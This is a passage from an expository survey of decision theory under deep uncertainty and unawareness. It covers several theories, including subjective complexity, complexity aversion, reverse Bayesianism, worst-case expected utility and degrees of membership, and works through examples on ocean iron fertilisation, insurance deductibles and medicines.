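Unlike Ghirardato's and Mukerji's theories, this one gives the agent probabilities within each state. Walker and Dietz illustrate the difference with a choice between cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 90 per cent by 2050 and cutting them by 30 per cent. The states are again a climate that is sensitive to greenhouse gases and one that is less so. Walker and Dietz argue that people understand the climate and the economy so poorly that either policy could have almost any payoff in either state.

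If an agent knows only the set of possible payoffs, the two policies look the same to it, and so do the two states. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two cuts, and it has no reason to hope that the climate is less sensitive. Walker and Dietz consider it obvious that a sensitive climate is bad news and that the larger cut is better if the climate is sensitive. Their agent can hold both views because it can think good payoffs more likely under one policy than under the other.

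It can also respond to evidence that doesn't rule anything out. With 50 in φ, the scheme's value rises from 25.5 to about 71 if the policy-maker concludes from trials that the iron works with probability 0.95 in each state. Under the worst-case rule, the value would stay at 0.

Remote catastrophes remain a problem. Suppose that, before any trials, the policy-maker hears of a one-in-a-million chance that the iron yields −1,000 in s₂. This lowers the scheme's average payoff by about 0.0005. With 100 in φ, the scheme's value drops from 32.2 to about 31, and the policy-maker still chooses the iron. With 50, it drops from 25.5 to about −132, and the policy-maker rejects the iron. The decision now depends on how φ behaves at losses far larger than any the policy-maker has faced, and small bets would reveal little about that.

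### Probabilities for effects the agent can't explain

The theory requires the policy-maker to say how likely the iron is to yield 100 in s₁, even though the policy-maker has no idea what would make the iron succeed or fail. Walker and Dietz treat the policy-maker's willingness to bet on a result as evidence that it assigns that result a probability. They concede that fully testing their conditions would be infeasible in most practical settings, but point out that the same is true of most rival theories, including Savage's.

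That is a fair reply to a complaint about measurement, but it doesn't show that the policy-maker has any good reason for its probabilities. A policy-maker forced to bet on the iron will have to name a price, even if that price isn't based on any knowledge of the ocean.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, are more optimistic about such judgements. They discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried it on the scale required, and its side effects are mostly unknown, but Steele and Stefánsson argue that a policy-maker can still estimate roughly how good or bad it would be. People make similar judgements in ordinary life. They can decide whether a film festival is worth attending without being able to describe the films they will discover there, and allow for "some unusual road incident" on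 the way to work without listing the possible incidents.

Festivals and roads, like the commuter's route, have a record of past surprises. The policy-maker considering a first attempt to cool the planet can look at how other new technologies turned out, but must decide which are comparable.

Steele and Stefánsson also show that caution about unknown side effects can be consistent with expected utility. A policy-maker might prefer to go ahead in every eventuality they can describe, yet decide against it because they expect the eventualities they can't describe to be bad enough to outweigh the rest. This requires pessimism about what they might have missed, but no special attitude to ignorance. A refusal to use the iron or the particles is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of ignorance aversion.

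The oil trader's choices are harder to explain this way. If she thinks the futures will do badly, she should dislike the oil bet but be keener on the reverse bet. She turns down both, so pessimism about the futures can't be the reason. Fear of a catastrophic loss can't be the reason either, because each bet pays either $100 or nothing.

In a more general version of the theory, the agent can be more cautious about some things it doesn't understand than about others. Suppose the trader could put $1 million into the NASDAQ share index. She doesn't understand that investment either, and if peace holds, she thinks a return above $1.2 million on the index is about as likely as one above $1.1 million on the futures. She may still prefer to bet on the oil, and prefer it again when the bets are reversed, because she is an expert on oil and not on shares. Walker and Dietz allow for this by giving each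 source of uncertainty its own φ. The agent then doesn't need preferences about complicated bets that depend on both investments.

### Why not use the oil price as the state?

The trader's table has columns for the price of oil, so it seems she could treat each possible price as a state. Every oil bet would then pay a definite amount in each state, she would understand all four bets, and her two choices would look like a plain mistake.

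Walker and Dietz give two replies on her behalf. One is that she can't be sure every price is possible in a logically consistent state of affairs. This reply seems weak, since she could give an impossible price a probability of zero. The other is that "the price is $110" is another way of saying that the futures pay $1.1 million. Like "the iron works well", the statement gives the result without describing the circumstances that produce it.

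The second reply is better, but it also casts doubt on bets that everyone thinks they understand. In the 2011 version, the trader's alternative to oil was a roulette wheel, with the numbered pockets as states. "The ball lands in pocket 7" doesn't explain why the ball lands there, any more than "the price is $110" explains the price. If a state has to explain the result, she doesn't understand roulette, but if it only has to determine the payoff, oil prices can serve as states too. She does have a good reason to assign particular probabilities for the wheel, which she lacks for oil.

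In the later versions, the horse replaces the wheel, and the trader does have an explanation, because she believes a recovered Mighty Monty is bound to win. But once she admits that recovered horses sometimes lose, her states no longer determine the result of the race, and she no longer understands the horse bet either. To understand it again, she would have to use "Mighty Monty wins" as a state, which is no more of an explanation than the price of oil.

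Walker and Dietz also consider an agent that is aware of every relevant fact but can't work out what the facts imply for its options. They suggest either defining awareness to include seeing all the logical connections, or assuming that a fully aware agent would be able to see them. Under that definition, the saver with forty pages of pension formulas isn't fully aware of them, even after reading every line. The assumption rules out a saver who is fully aware of the formulas but can't work out what they imply.

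## What if an act is fully described but too complex to evaluate?

The saver with forty pages of pension formulas has to work out what the plan would pay in each state, such as a long life with high inflation, and then judge what the plan is worth from a long list of payments. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2023) models an agent that can fill in every cell of its decision table but may be unable to put a value on a row.

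The bet on the millionth digit of π therefore falls outside this theory. It pays the same amount in every state, so an agent that could fill in the row would already know whether the bet pays $100 or nothing.

### Which acts can the agent price?

Valenzuela-Stookey calls an act well understood if the agent considers some sure payoff exactly as good. The pension plan is well understood if the saver is indifferent between it and a guaranteed $900 a month. The plan is not well understood if the saver would refuse $600 and accept $1,200 in place of the plan but can't decide about the amounts in between.

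Walker and Dietz use "understood" differently. Their policy-maker doesn't understand the ocean scheme but still values it at exactly 25.5, so the scheme would count as well understood in Valenzuela-Stookey's sense. A saver who has filled in the whole table understands the plan in Walker and Dietz's sense, even if the saver can't name a price for it.

Valenzuela-Stookey proves that, under certain axioms, an act is well understood exactly when it takes at most N different values. N is at least 2 and can differ between people, and an observer can infer it from an agent's choices. If N is infinite, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Apart from background conditions such as transitivity, the result rests on four axioms:

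1. The agent understands every act with only two payoffs, such as a bet on rain.
2. If the agent understands an act, it also understands any act that draws the same distinctions between states or fewer. Someone who understands a plan with different payments for hot, mild and cold years also understands one that treats hot and mild years alike.
3. Redrawing the line between two of the events doesn't make an act harder to understand. The agent still understands the plan if some of the hot years now count as mild.
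4. Changing what a well-understood act pays in an event with probability zero makes no difference to its value.

Mainly because of the third axiom, only the number of payoffs in an act determines whether an agent understands it. Redrawing one line at a time can turn any three-event division of the states into any other, so an agent that understands one act with three payoffs must understand all of them.

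This classifies some difficult acts as easy. Suppose a pension pays a bonus of $10,000 if a forty-page formula gives a result above 1, and nothing otherwise. It has only two payoffs, so the agent must be able to evaluate it. A bet that pays the face value of a die roll in dollars has six payoffs and may be too complex. Valenzuela-Stookey deliberately locates complexity in combining payoffs across events, not in the events themselves.

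The 2023 version also contains a more general theory without the third axiom. In that theory, an agent might understand a plan with different payments for five age bands, but not one with different payments for three ranges of an exchange rate. The earlier version, *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), starts by counting payoffs. It also gives more prominence to a model of learning that the 2023 version moves to an appendix.

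### Learning from a small sample

In the learning model, the agent has a limited number of past observations of the state. It estimates an act's expected payoff by averaging the payoffs the act would have had in those cases. It then resamples the data many times to see how far off the estimate might be.

An act that pays 0, 40, 80 and 120 in four equally likely events has an expected value of 60. An estimate of that value from 20 observations has a standard error, a measure of its typical error, of 10. If the act instead pays 20 in either of the first two events and 100 in either of the last two, the expected value is still 60, but the standard error falls to about 8.9 because how often each event within a pair appears in the sample no longer matters. If large errors make an agent reluctant to compare an act with a sure payoff, the agent will find the act with merged events easier to judge.

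That supports the second axiom, but it supports counting payoffs less strongly. A bet that pays 120 or 0 with equal probability has only two payoffs, yet its standard error from 20 observations is about 13.4, more than for the act with four. Valenzuela-Stookey explains in the 2020 version that the learning model implies only that some acts with a simpler division of the states are well understood. The theory needs further conditions to conclude that all of them are. One is that mixing an act with a sure payoff doesn't change how it compares with other sure payoffs. The learning model's rule doesn't generally satisfy this condition, because errors grow with the stakes.

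### Bracketing a complex act

Suppose N is 2, utility is linear, and the agent is considering the act that pays 0, 40, 80 and 120. The act is too complex for the agent to evaluate, but the agent can compare it with simpler acts. One act dominates another if it is at least as good in every state, and the agent always recognises dominance.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Expected value |
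|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple act that the complex act dominates | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Complex act | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 60 |
| Worst simple act that dominates the complex act | 40 | 40 | 120 | 120 | 80 |

The agent can conclude that the complex act is worth at least 40 and at most 80. It prefers the act to a sure 30 and prefers a sure 90 to the act, but it can't rank the act against a sure 50. With N = 3, the bounds tighten to 50 and 70, and with N = 4, the agent values the act at exactly 60.

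Valenzuela-Stookey calls these preferences Simple Bounds. The agent ranks act f at least as high as act g if f dominates g, or if the lower bound of f is at least as high as the upper bound of g. For example, an act that pays 30, 20, 10 and 0 in the same four events has an upper bound of 20. The agent prefers the original act, whose lower bound is 40, even though the original act pays less in event 1.

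A separate axiom rules out any other way of comparing complex acts, including an obvious shortcut. Suppose a rival act pays 10 more than the original in events 1, 2 and 3, and 10 less in event 4. Most people would quickly see that the rival is better on average, but this agent can't rank the two because the rival's lower bound, 50, is below the original's upper bound, 80. The 2020 version discusses a related rule, based on the difference between two acts, but excludes it because it isn't always transitive.

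### Cautious and reckless choices

An agent that can't rank an act against a sure 50 may still have to choose. Valenzuela-Stookey considers two axioms for this situation:

- **Caution:** if the agent cannot establish that an act is at least as good as a sure payoff, it treats the sure payoff as at least as good as the act.
- **Abandon:** if the agent cannot establish that a sure payoff is at least as good as an act, it treats the act as at least as good as the sure payoff.

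Together with some consistency conditions, Caution leads the agent to value every act at its lower bound, and Abandon leads it to use the upper bound. The cautious agent values the complex act at 40 and takes the sure 50. The reckless agent values it at 80 and takes the act. (An agent could also stay with a default option, as the economist Truman Bewley proposed.)

The cautious agent's value for an act f is

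V(f) = the maximum, over all divisions of the states into N events, of P(E₁) × (lowest utility of f in E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × (lowest utility of f in Eₙ), with n = N

This resembles the worst-case version of Ghirardato's formula, but Ghirardato's agent uses the same coarse states for every act and doesn't know which outcome it will get within each state. Valenzuela-Stookey's agent knows the payoff in every state, but simplifies each act by grouping states and rounding payoffs down, using whichever grouping loses the least value for that act.

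Because the cautious agent rounds down, they are indifferent between the complex act and the simple act that pays 0, 0, 80 and 80, even though the complex act pays 40 more in events 2 and 4. In an application that appears only in the 2020 version, an employer takes advantage of this. Instead of paying a worker 0, 40, 80 or 120 depending on output, the employer can offer 0, 0, 80 and 80. The cautious worker values both contracts at 40 and puts in the same effort, but the employer's expected wage bill falls from 60 to 40. The employer's best contract therefore never has more than N wage levels.

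An employer does better by offering a reckless worker a complicated contract that includes a jump in pay near the top. The worker rounds the other wages up towards this higher pay, and so accepts a contract that costs the employer less than the worker thinks it is worth.

### When hedging makes an act worse

Epstein and colleagues' agent splits its budget between two ocean schemes because each might succeed when the other fails, but splitting a stake can be worse for Valenzuela-Stookey's cautious agent. Suppose again that N is 2 and the four events are equally likely. One bet pays 80 in events 3 and 4, and another pays 80 in events 2 and 4.

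| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Expected value | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 3 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Bet on 2 or 4 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Half of each | 0 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 30 |

The mixture has three payoffs, so the agent has to simplify it. The best simple act that the mixture dominates pays 0 in event 1 and 40 in the other three, and is worth 30. The mixture is less risky than either bet and has the same expected value, yet the cautious agent would rather have one of the bets alone. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, by contrast, mixing two equally good acts never lowers their value. A reckless agent would welcome the mixture, because its upper bound is 50.

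Mixing two simple acts that the cautious agent values equally never helps. The agent already values each one at its full expected utility, and any rounding of the mixture can only lower that value. Mixing complex acts can help if the result is simpler. Suppose one act yields 120, 80, 40 and 0 in four possible states, and another yields 0, 40, 80 and 120 in the same states. The cautious agent values each at 40, but an equal mixture of the two yields 60 in every state, so the agent values it at 60.

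The prediction that hedging hurts depends on the agent considering only the combined payoffs. A person who held half of each bet could value the two halves separately at 20 each and add them to get 40. Valenzuela-Stookey's agent can't do this, because the theory defines an act only by what it pays in each state, not by how the agent put it together.

### Disliking complexity

People may avoid a complex act even if they know exactly what it is worth. Gu and Chan (2024), in *Complexity Aversion*, model an agent that understands every act but finds complex ones costly to consider. It values an act f at

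V(f) = expected utility of f − C(f)

The cost C depends on which states have different payoffs under the act. C is zero for a sure payoff, and it can't fall when the payoffs divide the states more finely.

In Gu and Chan's example, an investor chooses between a sure 2 and an investment that pays 1, 3 or 4 in three equally likely states of the economy. If utility is linear, the investment is worth about 2.67, ignoring the cost of considering an act with three different payoffs. For an investor who takes the sure 2, that cost must be at least 0.67.

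If the cost is higher, at 1.2, the investor will also turn down an investment that pays 2, 3 or 4, because 3 − 1.2 = 1.8, which is less than the sure 2. Yet this investment never pays less than 2 and usually pays more. Gu and Chan weaken the usual dominance condition to allow such choices. A cautious agent in Valenzuela-Stookey's theory would never value the investment below 2, because it dominates a sure payoff of 2.

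The two theories also differ over small changes in payoffs. If the payoffs are 2, 2.01 and 2.02, the investment is almost the same as a sure 2, but Gu and Chan's investor still subtracts the full cost of 1.2 and values it at only 0.81. With N = 2, a cautious agent values it at just over 2. Valenzuela-Stookey criticises models with additive costs for these sudden drops in value. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) makes complexity depend on how dissimilar the outcomes seem to the agent. Even in this theory, an agent that is very sensitive to complexity can choose a dominated lottery unless its utility rises steeply enough from worse outcomes to better ones.

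In Gu and Chan's model, news can make an act simpler. If the investor learns that the economy is in the second state, the original investment pays 3 for certain and has no complexity cost, so the investor now chooses it over the sure 2. The choice changes because the news leaves fewer payoffs to consider and also changes the investor's beliefs.

The rule for less conclusive news is harder to accept. The agent finds the lowest-cost act that groups the remaining states in the same way, then divides its cost by the prior probability of the news. Suppose cost depends only on the number of payoffs, and an act has two payoffs both before and after news that had a prior probability of 1/10. The act becomes ten times as costly to consider, even though fewer states remain. Gu and Chan describe the division by probability as a technical device for their proof.

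### When only sure payoffs are easy

Both theories so far assume that the agent can compare acts state by state. *An Axiomatic Approach to Failures in Contingent Reasoning* (Miyashita and Nakamura, 2021, University of Tokyo working paper) drops this assumption. Its agent can easily compare sure payoffs, but it can rank two different uncertain acts only if it can find a sure payoff between them.

The agent uses one set of probability assignments to judge f, the act it might prefer, and a possibly different set to judge the alternative, g. It ranks f above g only if the lowest expected utility of f under the first set is at least as high as the highest expected utility of g under the second.

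Suppose f pays 100 if a coin lands heads and 20 if it lands tails, while g pays 90 and 10. Compared state by state, f pays 10 more either way. But if the agent thinks the probability of heads could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, f is worth at least 52 and g up to 58. The agent gets these values by using a probability of 0.4 for heads when it evaluates f and 0.6 when it evaluates g, so it can't tell that f is better.

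Miyashita and Nakamura apply this to second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. Yet in experiments, many people bid something else. A bidder may imagine low rival bids when considering a high bid, and high rival bids when considering a bid equal to the item's worth to them. If the bidder considers every belief about the rivals possible, the theory can't rule out any bid, but with narrower sets of beliefs it predicts a limited range. A 2022 revision of *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020), by Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, incorporated the Tokyo paper and independent work on the same model.

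In Miyashita and Nakamura's theory, if this agent has to choose and its two sets of beliefs are the same, the Caution axiom leads to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, under which hedging never hurts. In Valenzuela-Stookey's theory, an agent that satisfies the same axiom may avoid hedging. The results differ because the two agents find different things difficult. Miyashita and Nakamura's agent gains from a mixture that is closer to a sure payoff, while Valenzuela-Stookey's agent loses if the mixture has too many payoffs.

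### Saving and buying insurance

Valenzuela-Stookey applies the cautious model to saving. Suppose a share is equally likely to return −10, 0, 10 or 20 per cent, so its average return is 5 per cent. With linear utility and N = 2, a cautious investor rounds the returns down to −10, −10, 10 and 10 per cent, which average zero. The investor therefore prefers a safe bond that pays 2 per cent.

Valenzuela-Stookey shows that, for a standard family of utility functions with enough risk aversion, a cautious saver puts a larger share of savings into the safe asset than an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would. The cautious saver also saves more in total, even though saving looks less profitable, because they expect to be poorer in the future, when an extra dollar would seem more valuable.

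If the typical investor is cautious, a lower N also lowers the price of risky assets. Valenzuela-Stookey offers this as an explanation of the equity premium puzzle, the finding that shares have earned more relative to safe assets than standard models can account for. The explanation depends on investors being cautious, because a limited capacity to evaluate shares would raise their price if investors were reckless. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary pessimism about returns if prices are the only evidence.

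The insurance predictions are more specific. Suppose a buyer with linear utility is equally likely to lose $0, $300, $600 or $900. A policy has a deductible, the amount the buyer must pay before the insurer covers the rest. A cautious buyer with N = 2 rounds wealth down, so rounds these payments up.

| | No loss | $300 loss | $600 loss | $900 loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 deductible, actual payment | $0 | $300 | $500 | $500 | $325 |
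| $500 deductible, as the cautious buyer values it | $0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | $375 |
| $400 deductible, actual payment | $0 | $300 | $400 | $400 | $275 |
| $400 deductible, as the cautious buyer values it | $0 | $400 | $400 | $400 | $300 |

Lowering the deductible by $100 saves $50 on average, but the cautious buyer would pay up to $75 for it, because they treat a $300 loss as if they would have to pay the whole deductible. In general, when the insurer covers everything above the deductible, buyers with a lower N will pay more for a given reduction. They will also pay more to lower a cap on their total payments. If a policy already has such a cap and covers a high enough share of losses, they don't care if that share changes further.

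A cautious buyer may even be indifferent between two policies when the lower-deductible policy costs as much extra in premium as it could ever save. This happens if the buyer groups having no loss with having a large one, and so assumes they will pay the full deductible in every case. This indifference is more likely among buyers who have a lower N or expect larger losses. Valenzuela-Stookey compares this pattern with field evidence on health insurance. The theory cannot explain why anyone would strictly prefer a policy that is worse in every state, though Gu and Chan's can.

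Gu and Chan's buyer would pay exactly $50 for the lower deductible in the table, because both policies divide the losses in the same way and so have the same complexity cost. The buyer would pay extra only for a change that made the policy simpler, such as removing the deductible. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), which separates the value of a lottery's prizes from the effect of its probability tree, also finds that predictions about deductibles depend on how a theory measures complexity.

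## How can a decision allow for possibilities nobody has listed?

The insurance buyer may find a policy hard to value, but knows every payment it could require. A policy-maker who pours iron into the ocean might cause something nobody has thought of. Writing a set of outcomes in each cell of the table doesn't allow for this, because the policy-maker can only include outcomes they have thought of.

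A decision table could include an extra column for possibilities nobody has listed. Machina (2003), in *States of the World and the State of Decision Theory*, suggests that an agent with reason to expect something unforeseen can do no better than end its list of states with a catch-all such as "none of the above". This residual state stands for every possibility the agent has not listed, and it is very unclear what an act would lead to in that state.

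| | s₁ | s₂ | Residual state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 40 | 20 | ? |
| Ocean iron, average payoff | 60 | 20 | ? |

The policy-maker now has to decide how much weight to give the new column and what to write in it.

Dekel and colleagues observe that contracts typically assign broad rights instead of prescribing an action for every event, and that people who write constitutions leave them vague so that others can adapt them later. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) recounts a 1999 disagreement about such contracts. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed that the parties assign a probability to unforeseen contingencies and a probability distribution to the payoffs if one occurs. Oliver Hart and John Moore criticised the proposal, arguing that the problem is describing contingencies, not foreseeing them. For example, two firms may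 both expect to argue about a component's quality but be unable to define quality in words a court could apply. Both pairs of economists still relied on probabilities and expected utility.

The policy-maker could follow Maskin and Tirole and give the residual state a probability of, say, 0.1. The ocean scheme is better by 10 on average in the listed states, and 0.9 × 10 = 0.1 × 90, so the policy-maker should choose the wind farm only if it expects the wind farm to be better by more than 90 in the residual state. The difficulty is that this expectation is an average over outcomes the policy-maker can't describe.

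### A utility for "none of the above"

In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) attach "none of the above" to outcomes instead of states. In their theory, a state specifies the outcome of every available act. Suppose a patient can take an old medicine or a new one, and each can succeed or fail, which gives four states. If each medicine might also have an outcome nobody has thought of, which Karni and Vierø label x, there are nine. The table shows them with invented probabilities.

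| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine leads to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine succeeds | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Old medicine fails | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Old medicine leads to x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Walker and Dietz's oil trader would object that these states only repeat the results of the acts. But Karni and Vierø treat a state as just one way the uncertainty could be resolved, and don't expect it to explain anything.

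A patient is choosing between an old medicine and a new one, and has enough experience of the old one to rule out surprises. The old medicine succeeds with probability 0.6. The new one succeeds with probability 0.7, but leads to an unknown outcome, x, with probability 0.1. If success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0, the old medicine is worth 0.6 and the new one is worth 0.7 + 0.1 × u(x), where u(x) is the patient's utility for x. The patient therefore takes the new medicine if u(x) is above −1 and the old one if it is below. For example, the new medicine is worth 0.5 to a patient with u(x) = −2 and 0.85 to a patient with u(x) = 1.5.

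Karni and Vierø interpret a low u(x) as fear of the unknown and a high one as excitement. But a low u(x) could also be a sober estimate, like the pessimism of Steele and Stefánsson's policy-maker about unknown side effects.

The theory assigns the same value to every unlisted outcome, from a mild rash to a fatal reaction, whichever act leads to it. A patient comparing a new medicine with an old one can therefore say that surprises are more likely with one than with the other, but not that the new medicine's surprises would be worse.

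In an older model by Simon Grant and John Quiggin, which Karni and Vierø discuss, the agent ranks every act open to unfavourable surprises below every act open to none, without estimating how likely surprises are. The patient would then have to refuse the new medicine however well it performed in trials. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a large enough advantage in the listed states can outweigh the fear of x.

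To keep the theory testable, Karni and Vierø allow only bets that someone could settle. Nobody can promise to deliver x, "something you have never thought of", if nothing new turns up. A bet can therefore deliver x only in states where an act leads to x, since by then the parties know what x is. Karni and Vierø don't just add x to the list of outcomes in a standard theory, because the agent would then have to rank an option that delivers x for certain, which nobody could describe or supply.

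An observer can still find out whether someone has x in mind. Suppose the patient would rather bet on the new medicine working than on the old one working, yet takes the old one. If the patient considered only success and failure, a bet on either medicine with those two results as prizes would be equivalent to taking it, so the two choices would contradict each other. They make sense for the patient with u(x) = −2, who thinks the new medicine is more likely to work but worries about what else it might do.

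### Making room for a discovery

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that an agent that discovers a new possibility should take its probability from all the old ones in proportion. For any two old states s and t that the agent thought possible,

new probability of s ÷ new probability of t = old probability of s ÷ old probability of t

Reverse Bayesianism gets its name from reversing ordinary Bayesian updating, in which an agent rules out some states and scales up the probabilities of the rest. In reverse Bayesianism, the agent adds states and scales down the probabilities of the old ones.

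One of Karni and Vierø's examples is Columbus, who could have considered reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a new continent. Suppose a captain had given those three results probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After hearing of the new continent, the captain gives a probability of 0.2 to landing there. The other probabilities fall to 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16, still in the ratio 5:3:2.

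The rule follows from an axiom that a discovery doesn't change the agent's choice between acts that differ only in the old states. This is often reasonable. Learning about pocket 00, for example, gives the roulette player from earlier no reason to prefer 7 to 12. The axiom is less reasonable for the captain, because a continent in the way makes it harder to reach India. Karni and Vierø treat learning that an act can't lead to some outcome as a separate step. If the captain concludes that no ship can reach India by that route, the probabilities of turning back, sinking and landing on the continent become 0.4, 0.27 and 0.33. A single discovery can therefore require two steps, and the proportional rule covers only one of them.

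The rule also doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. That is true, but the policy-maker still can't use the rule to decide how likely unlisted effects of the iron are.

The captain in this example gave no probability to a surprise beforehand, and the 2010 theory applies only to agents of that kind. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, the agent thinks it may make discoveries, and each discovery can change how many more it expects. When explorers mapped an unknown region, fewer unknown regions were left to find. The discovery of DNA's structure answered some questions but raised many others. Karni and Vierø measure this change in expectation by whether the agent becomes more or less willing to bet on a further surprise. They don't say which response is correct, because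 that depends on what the agent has found.

### An extra state for the worst case

Alon (2015), in *Worst-case expected utility*, fills the unknown column without asking the agent to assess the unknown. The agent behaves as if it had added one state for some unforeseen event, and as if each act would yield its own worst listed outcome there. It then maximises expected utility over the enlarged table. If the extra state has probability ε, the value of an act f is

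V(f) = (1 − ε) × expected utility of f in the listed states + ε × utility of the worst listed outcome of f

Alon presents this as a version of the common practice of planning for the worst case. When ε = 0, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and when ε = 1, only the worst outcome matters.

This makes the policy-maker more or less cautious depending on which outcomes it has already listed. If it uses the average payoffs in the table, both projects have a worst outcome of 20. The ocean scheme is then worth 40 − 20ε and the wind farm 30 − 10ε, so the ocean scheme is worth more for every ε below 1. If the policy-maker lists all four possible results of the iron, the worst is −20. The ocean scheme is then worth 40 − 60ε, so the wind farm is worth more if ε is above 0.2.

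The extra state counts against an act only if someone has already identified a bad outcome. A medicine with a long record may have a list of rare but serious side effects, while one that nobody has studied may have no list. Alon's agent marks down the first but not the second. This is a sensible guard against known dangers that may be more likely than they seem, but it gives little protection against unlisted ones.

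### Degrees of membership

Dominitz and Manski question whether an agent should have to divide possibilities so sharply into those on the list and those off it. They propose giving each listed state s a degree of membership μ(s) from 0 to 1, and giving the residual state r one too. A state with membership 0 is impossible, and one with membership 1 belongs fully on the list. The term "degree of membership" comes from fuzzy set theory, in which an object can partly belong to a set.

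Dominitz and Manski want a theory that helps people make better decisions, and they take one example from monetary policy. Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent modelled the US central bank from 1960 onward as dividing its belief among three theories of the economy. Economists had not yet developed two of these theories at the end of 1959, the date for which the model needed the bank's initial beliefs, so Cogley and Sargent gave each of the two a probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think it would have been more accurate to put both in a residual state, because the bank could not have assigned a probability to a theory nobody had proposed.

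Membership differs from probability in two ways:

- **No fixed total.** Probabilities must add up to one, but memberships need not. The policy-maker can raise the membership of the residual state and leave the others alone.
- **A different subject.** A probability says how likely a state is, given that the truth is somewhere on the list. Membership says how far the state belongs on the list at all.

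A committed Bayesian could interpret μ(s) as the probability that s is possible. Dominitz and Manski mention this interpretation but don't adopt it, because they want the theory to work for people who can't form credible probabilities.

The agent needs a decision rule that uses memberships. One option is to multiply an act's payoff in each state by that state's membership and add up the results. Used this way, membership is very close to probability. Memberships of 1, 1 and 0.3 produce the same ranking of acts as probabilities of about 0.43, 0.43 and 0.13. Dominitz and Manski recognise that such an equivalence holds for any list whose memberships have a finite total.

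Another option is minimax regret, which usually requires no probabilities. An act's regret in a state is how much less it yields there than the best available act. The agent finds each act's largest regret and chooses the act whose largest regret is smallest. Manski and two colleagues had earlier applied this rule to climate policy, treating six climate models as the possible states. Dominitz and Manski note that all six models may be wrong. In their version of the rule, the agent multiplies each regret by the state's membership before finding the largest.

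They reject a third candidate, which multiplies each payoff by the state's membership and judges each project by its lowest product. If both projects had positive payoffs in every state, any state with membership 0 would give each of them a product of 0. An impossible state would then be the worst case for both projects, and the policy-maker could not choose between them.

### Bounds on the difference

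The policy-maker still doesn't know what either project would yield in the residual state, but Dominitz and Manski suggest that it set limits on the difference between the two payoffs. Let D be the wind farm's payoff in the residual state minus the ocean scheme's, and suppose the policy-maker is confident that D is between −10 and 120. Then if something unexpected happens, the ocean scheme could do better than the wind farm by at most 10, or worse by at most 120.

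Give each listed state a membership of 1 and the residual state a membership of 0.3. In the listed states, the ocean scheme leads by 1 × (60 − 40) + 1 × (20 − 20) = 20. In the residual state, the wind farm's weighted advantage is somewhere between 0.3 × (−10) = −3 and 0.3 × 120 = 36. The weighted sum gives three possible answers:

- Choose the ocean scheme if its lead is at least the upper limit (20 ≥ 36, which is false).
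- Choose the wind farm if the ocean scheme's lead is at most the lower limit (20 ≤ −3, which is also false).
- Otherwise, there is no ranking.

The weighted sum doesn't rank the projects, because 20 lies between −3 and 36. The policy-maker can use weighted minimax regret to choose one instead.

| | Regret in s₁ | Regret in s₂ | Largest weighted regret in the residual state | Largest overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
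| Wind farm | 20 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Ocean iron | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The wind farm has the smaller maximum, so the policy-maker chooses it. If the policy-maker could raise the lower limit on D from −10 to 80, the wind farm's weighted advantage in the residual state would be at least 24. That is more than 20, so the weighted sum would also favour the wind farm.

Other limits lead to other choices, with the memberships unchanged.

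| Limits on D | Weighted advantage of the wind farm | Choice by weighted sum | Choice by minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 120 | −3 to 36 | No ranking | Wind farm |
| 80 to 120 | 24 to 36 | Wind farm | Wind farm |
| −10 to 60 | −3 to 18 | Ocean iron | Ocean iron |
| −130 to 120 | −39 to 36 | No ranking | Ocean iron |

In the last row, the iron could do slightly more unexpected good than unexpected harm, compared with the wind farm. The largest regret is then 39 for the wind farm and 36 for the iron, so minimax regret favours the iron. If the limits are equally far from zero in both directions, minimax regret never strictly favours the wind farm here. Caution is therefore justified only if the policy-maker believes both that the list of states is incomplete and that the iron could fall further short of expectations than the wind farm could.

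Dominitz and Manski use this to interpret the precautionary principle, which favours safe options over those that may bring unpleasant surprises. They quote Grant and Quiggin, who base the principle on the premise that most surprises are unpleasant. In Dominitz and Manski's terms, the safe option is never worse in the residual state and may be much better, so the lower limit on D is at least zero and the upper limit is large.

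With a membership of 0.3, the weighted sum favours the wind farm only if it is better by about 67 or more in every unlisted possibility (0.3 × 67 ≈ 20), so a lower limit of zero isn't enough. Minimax regret requires only that the wind farm might be better by that much, provided the iron couldn't be better by a similar amount. Two policy-makers with the same beliefs about the iron can therefore disagree about precaution because one wants evidence that surprises would be bad, while the other needs only the possibility.

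It may also be unclear which option is the safe one. Dominitz and Manski worry that warming could exceed the forecasts of every existing climate model, and suggest that aggressive cuts in emissions may be the safe policy. But if warming were that severe, a scheme that removes a lot of carbon dioxide might be worth more than anyone had expected. So the residual state could contain reasons to add the iron as well as reasons not to.

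### When the list gets longer

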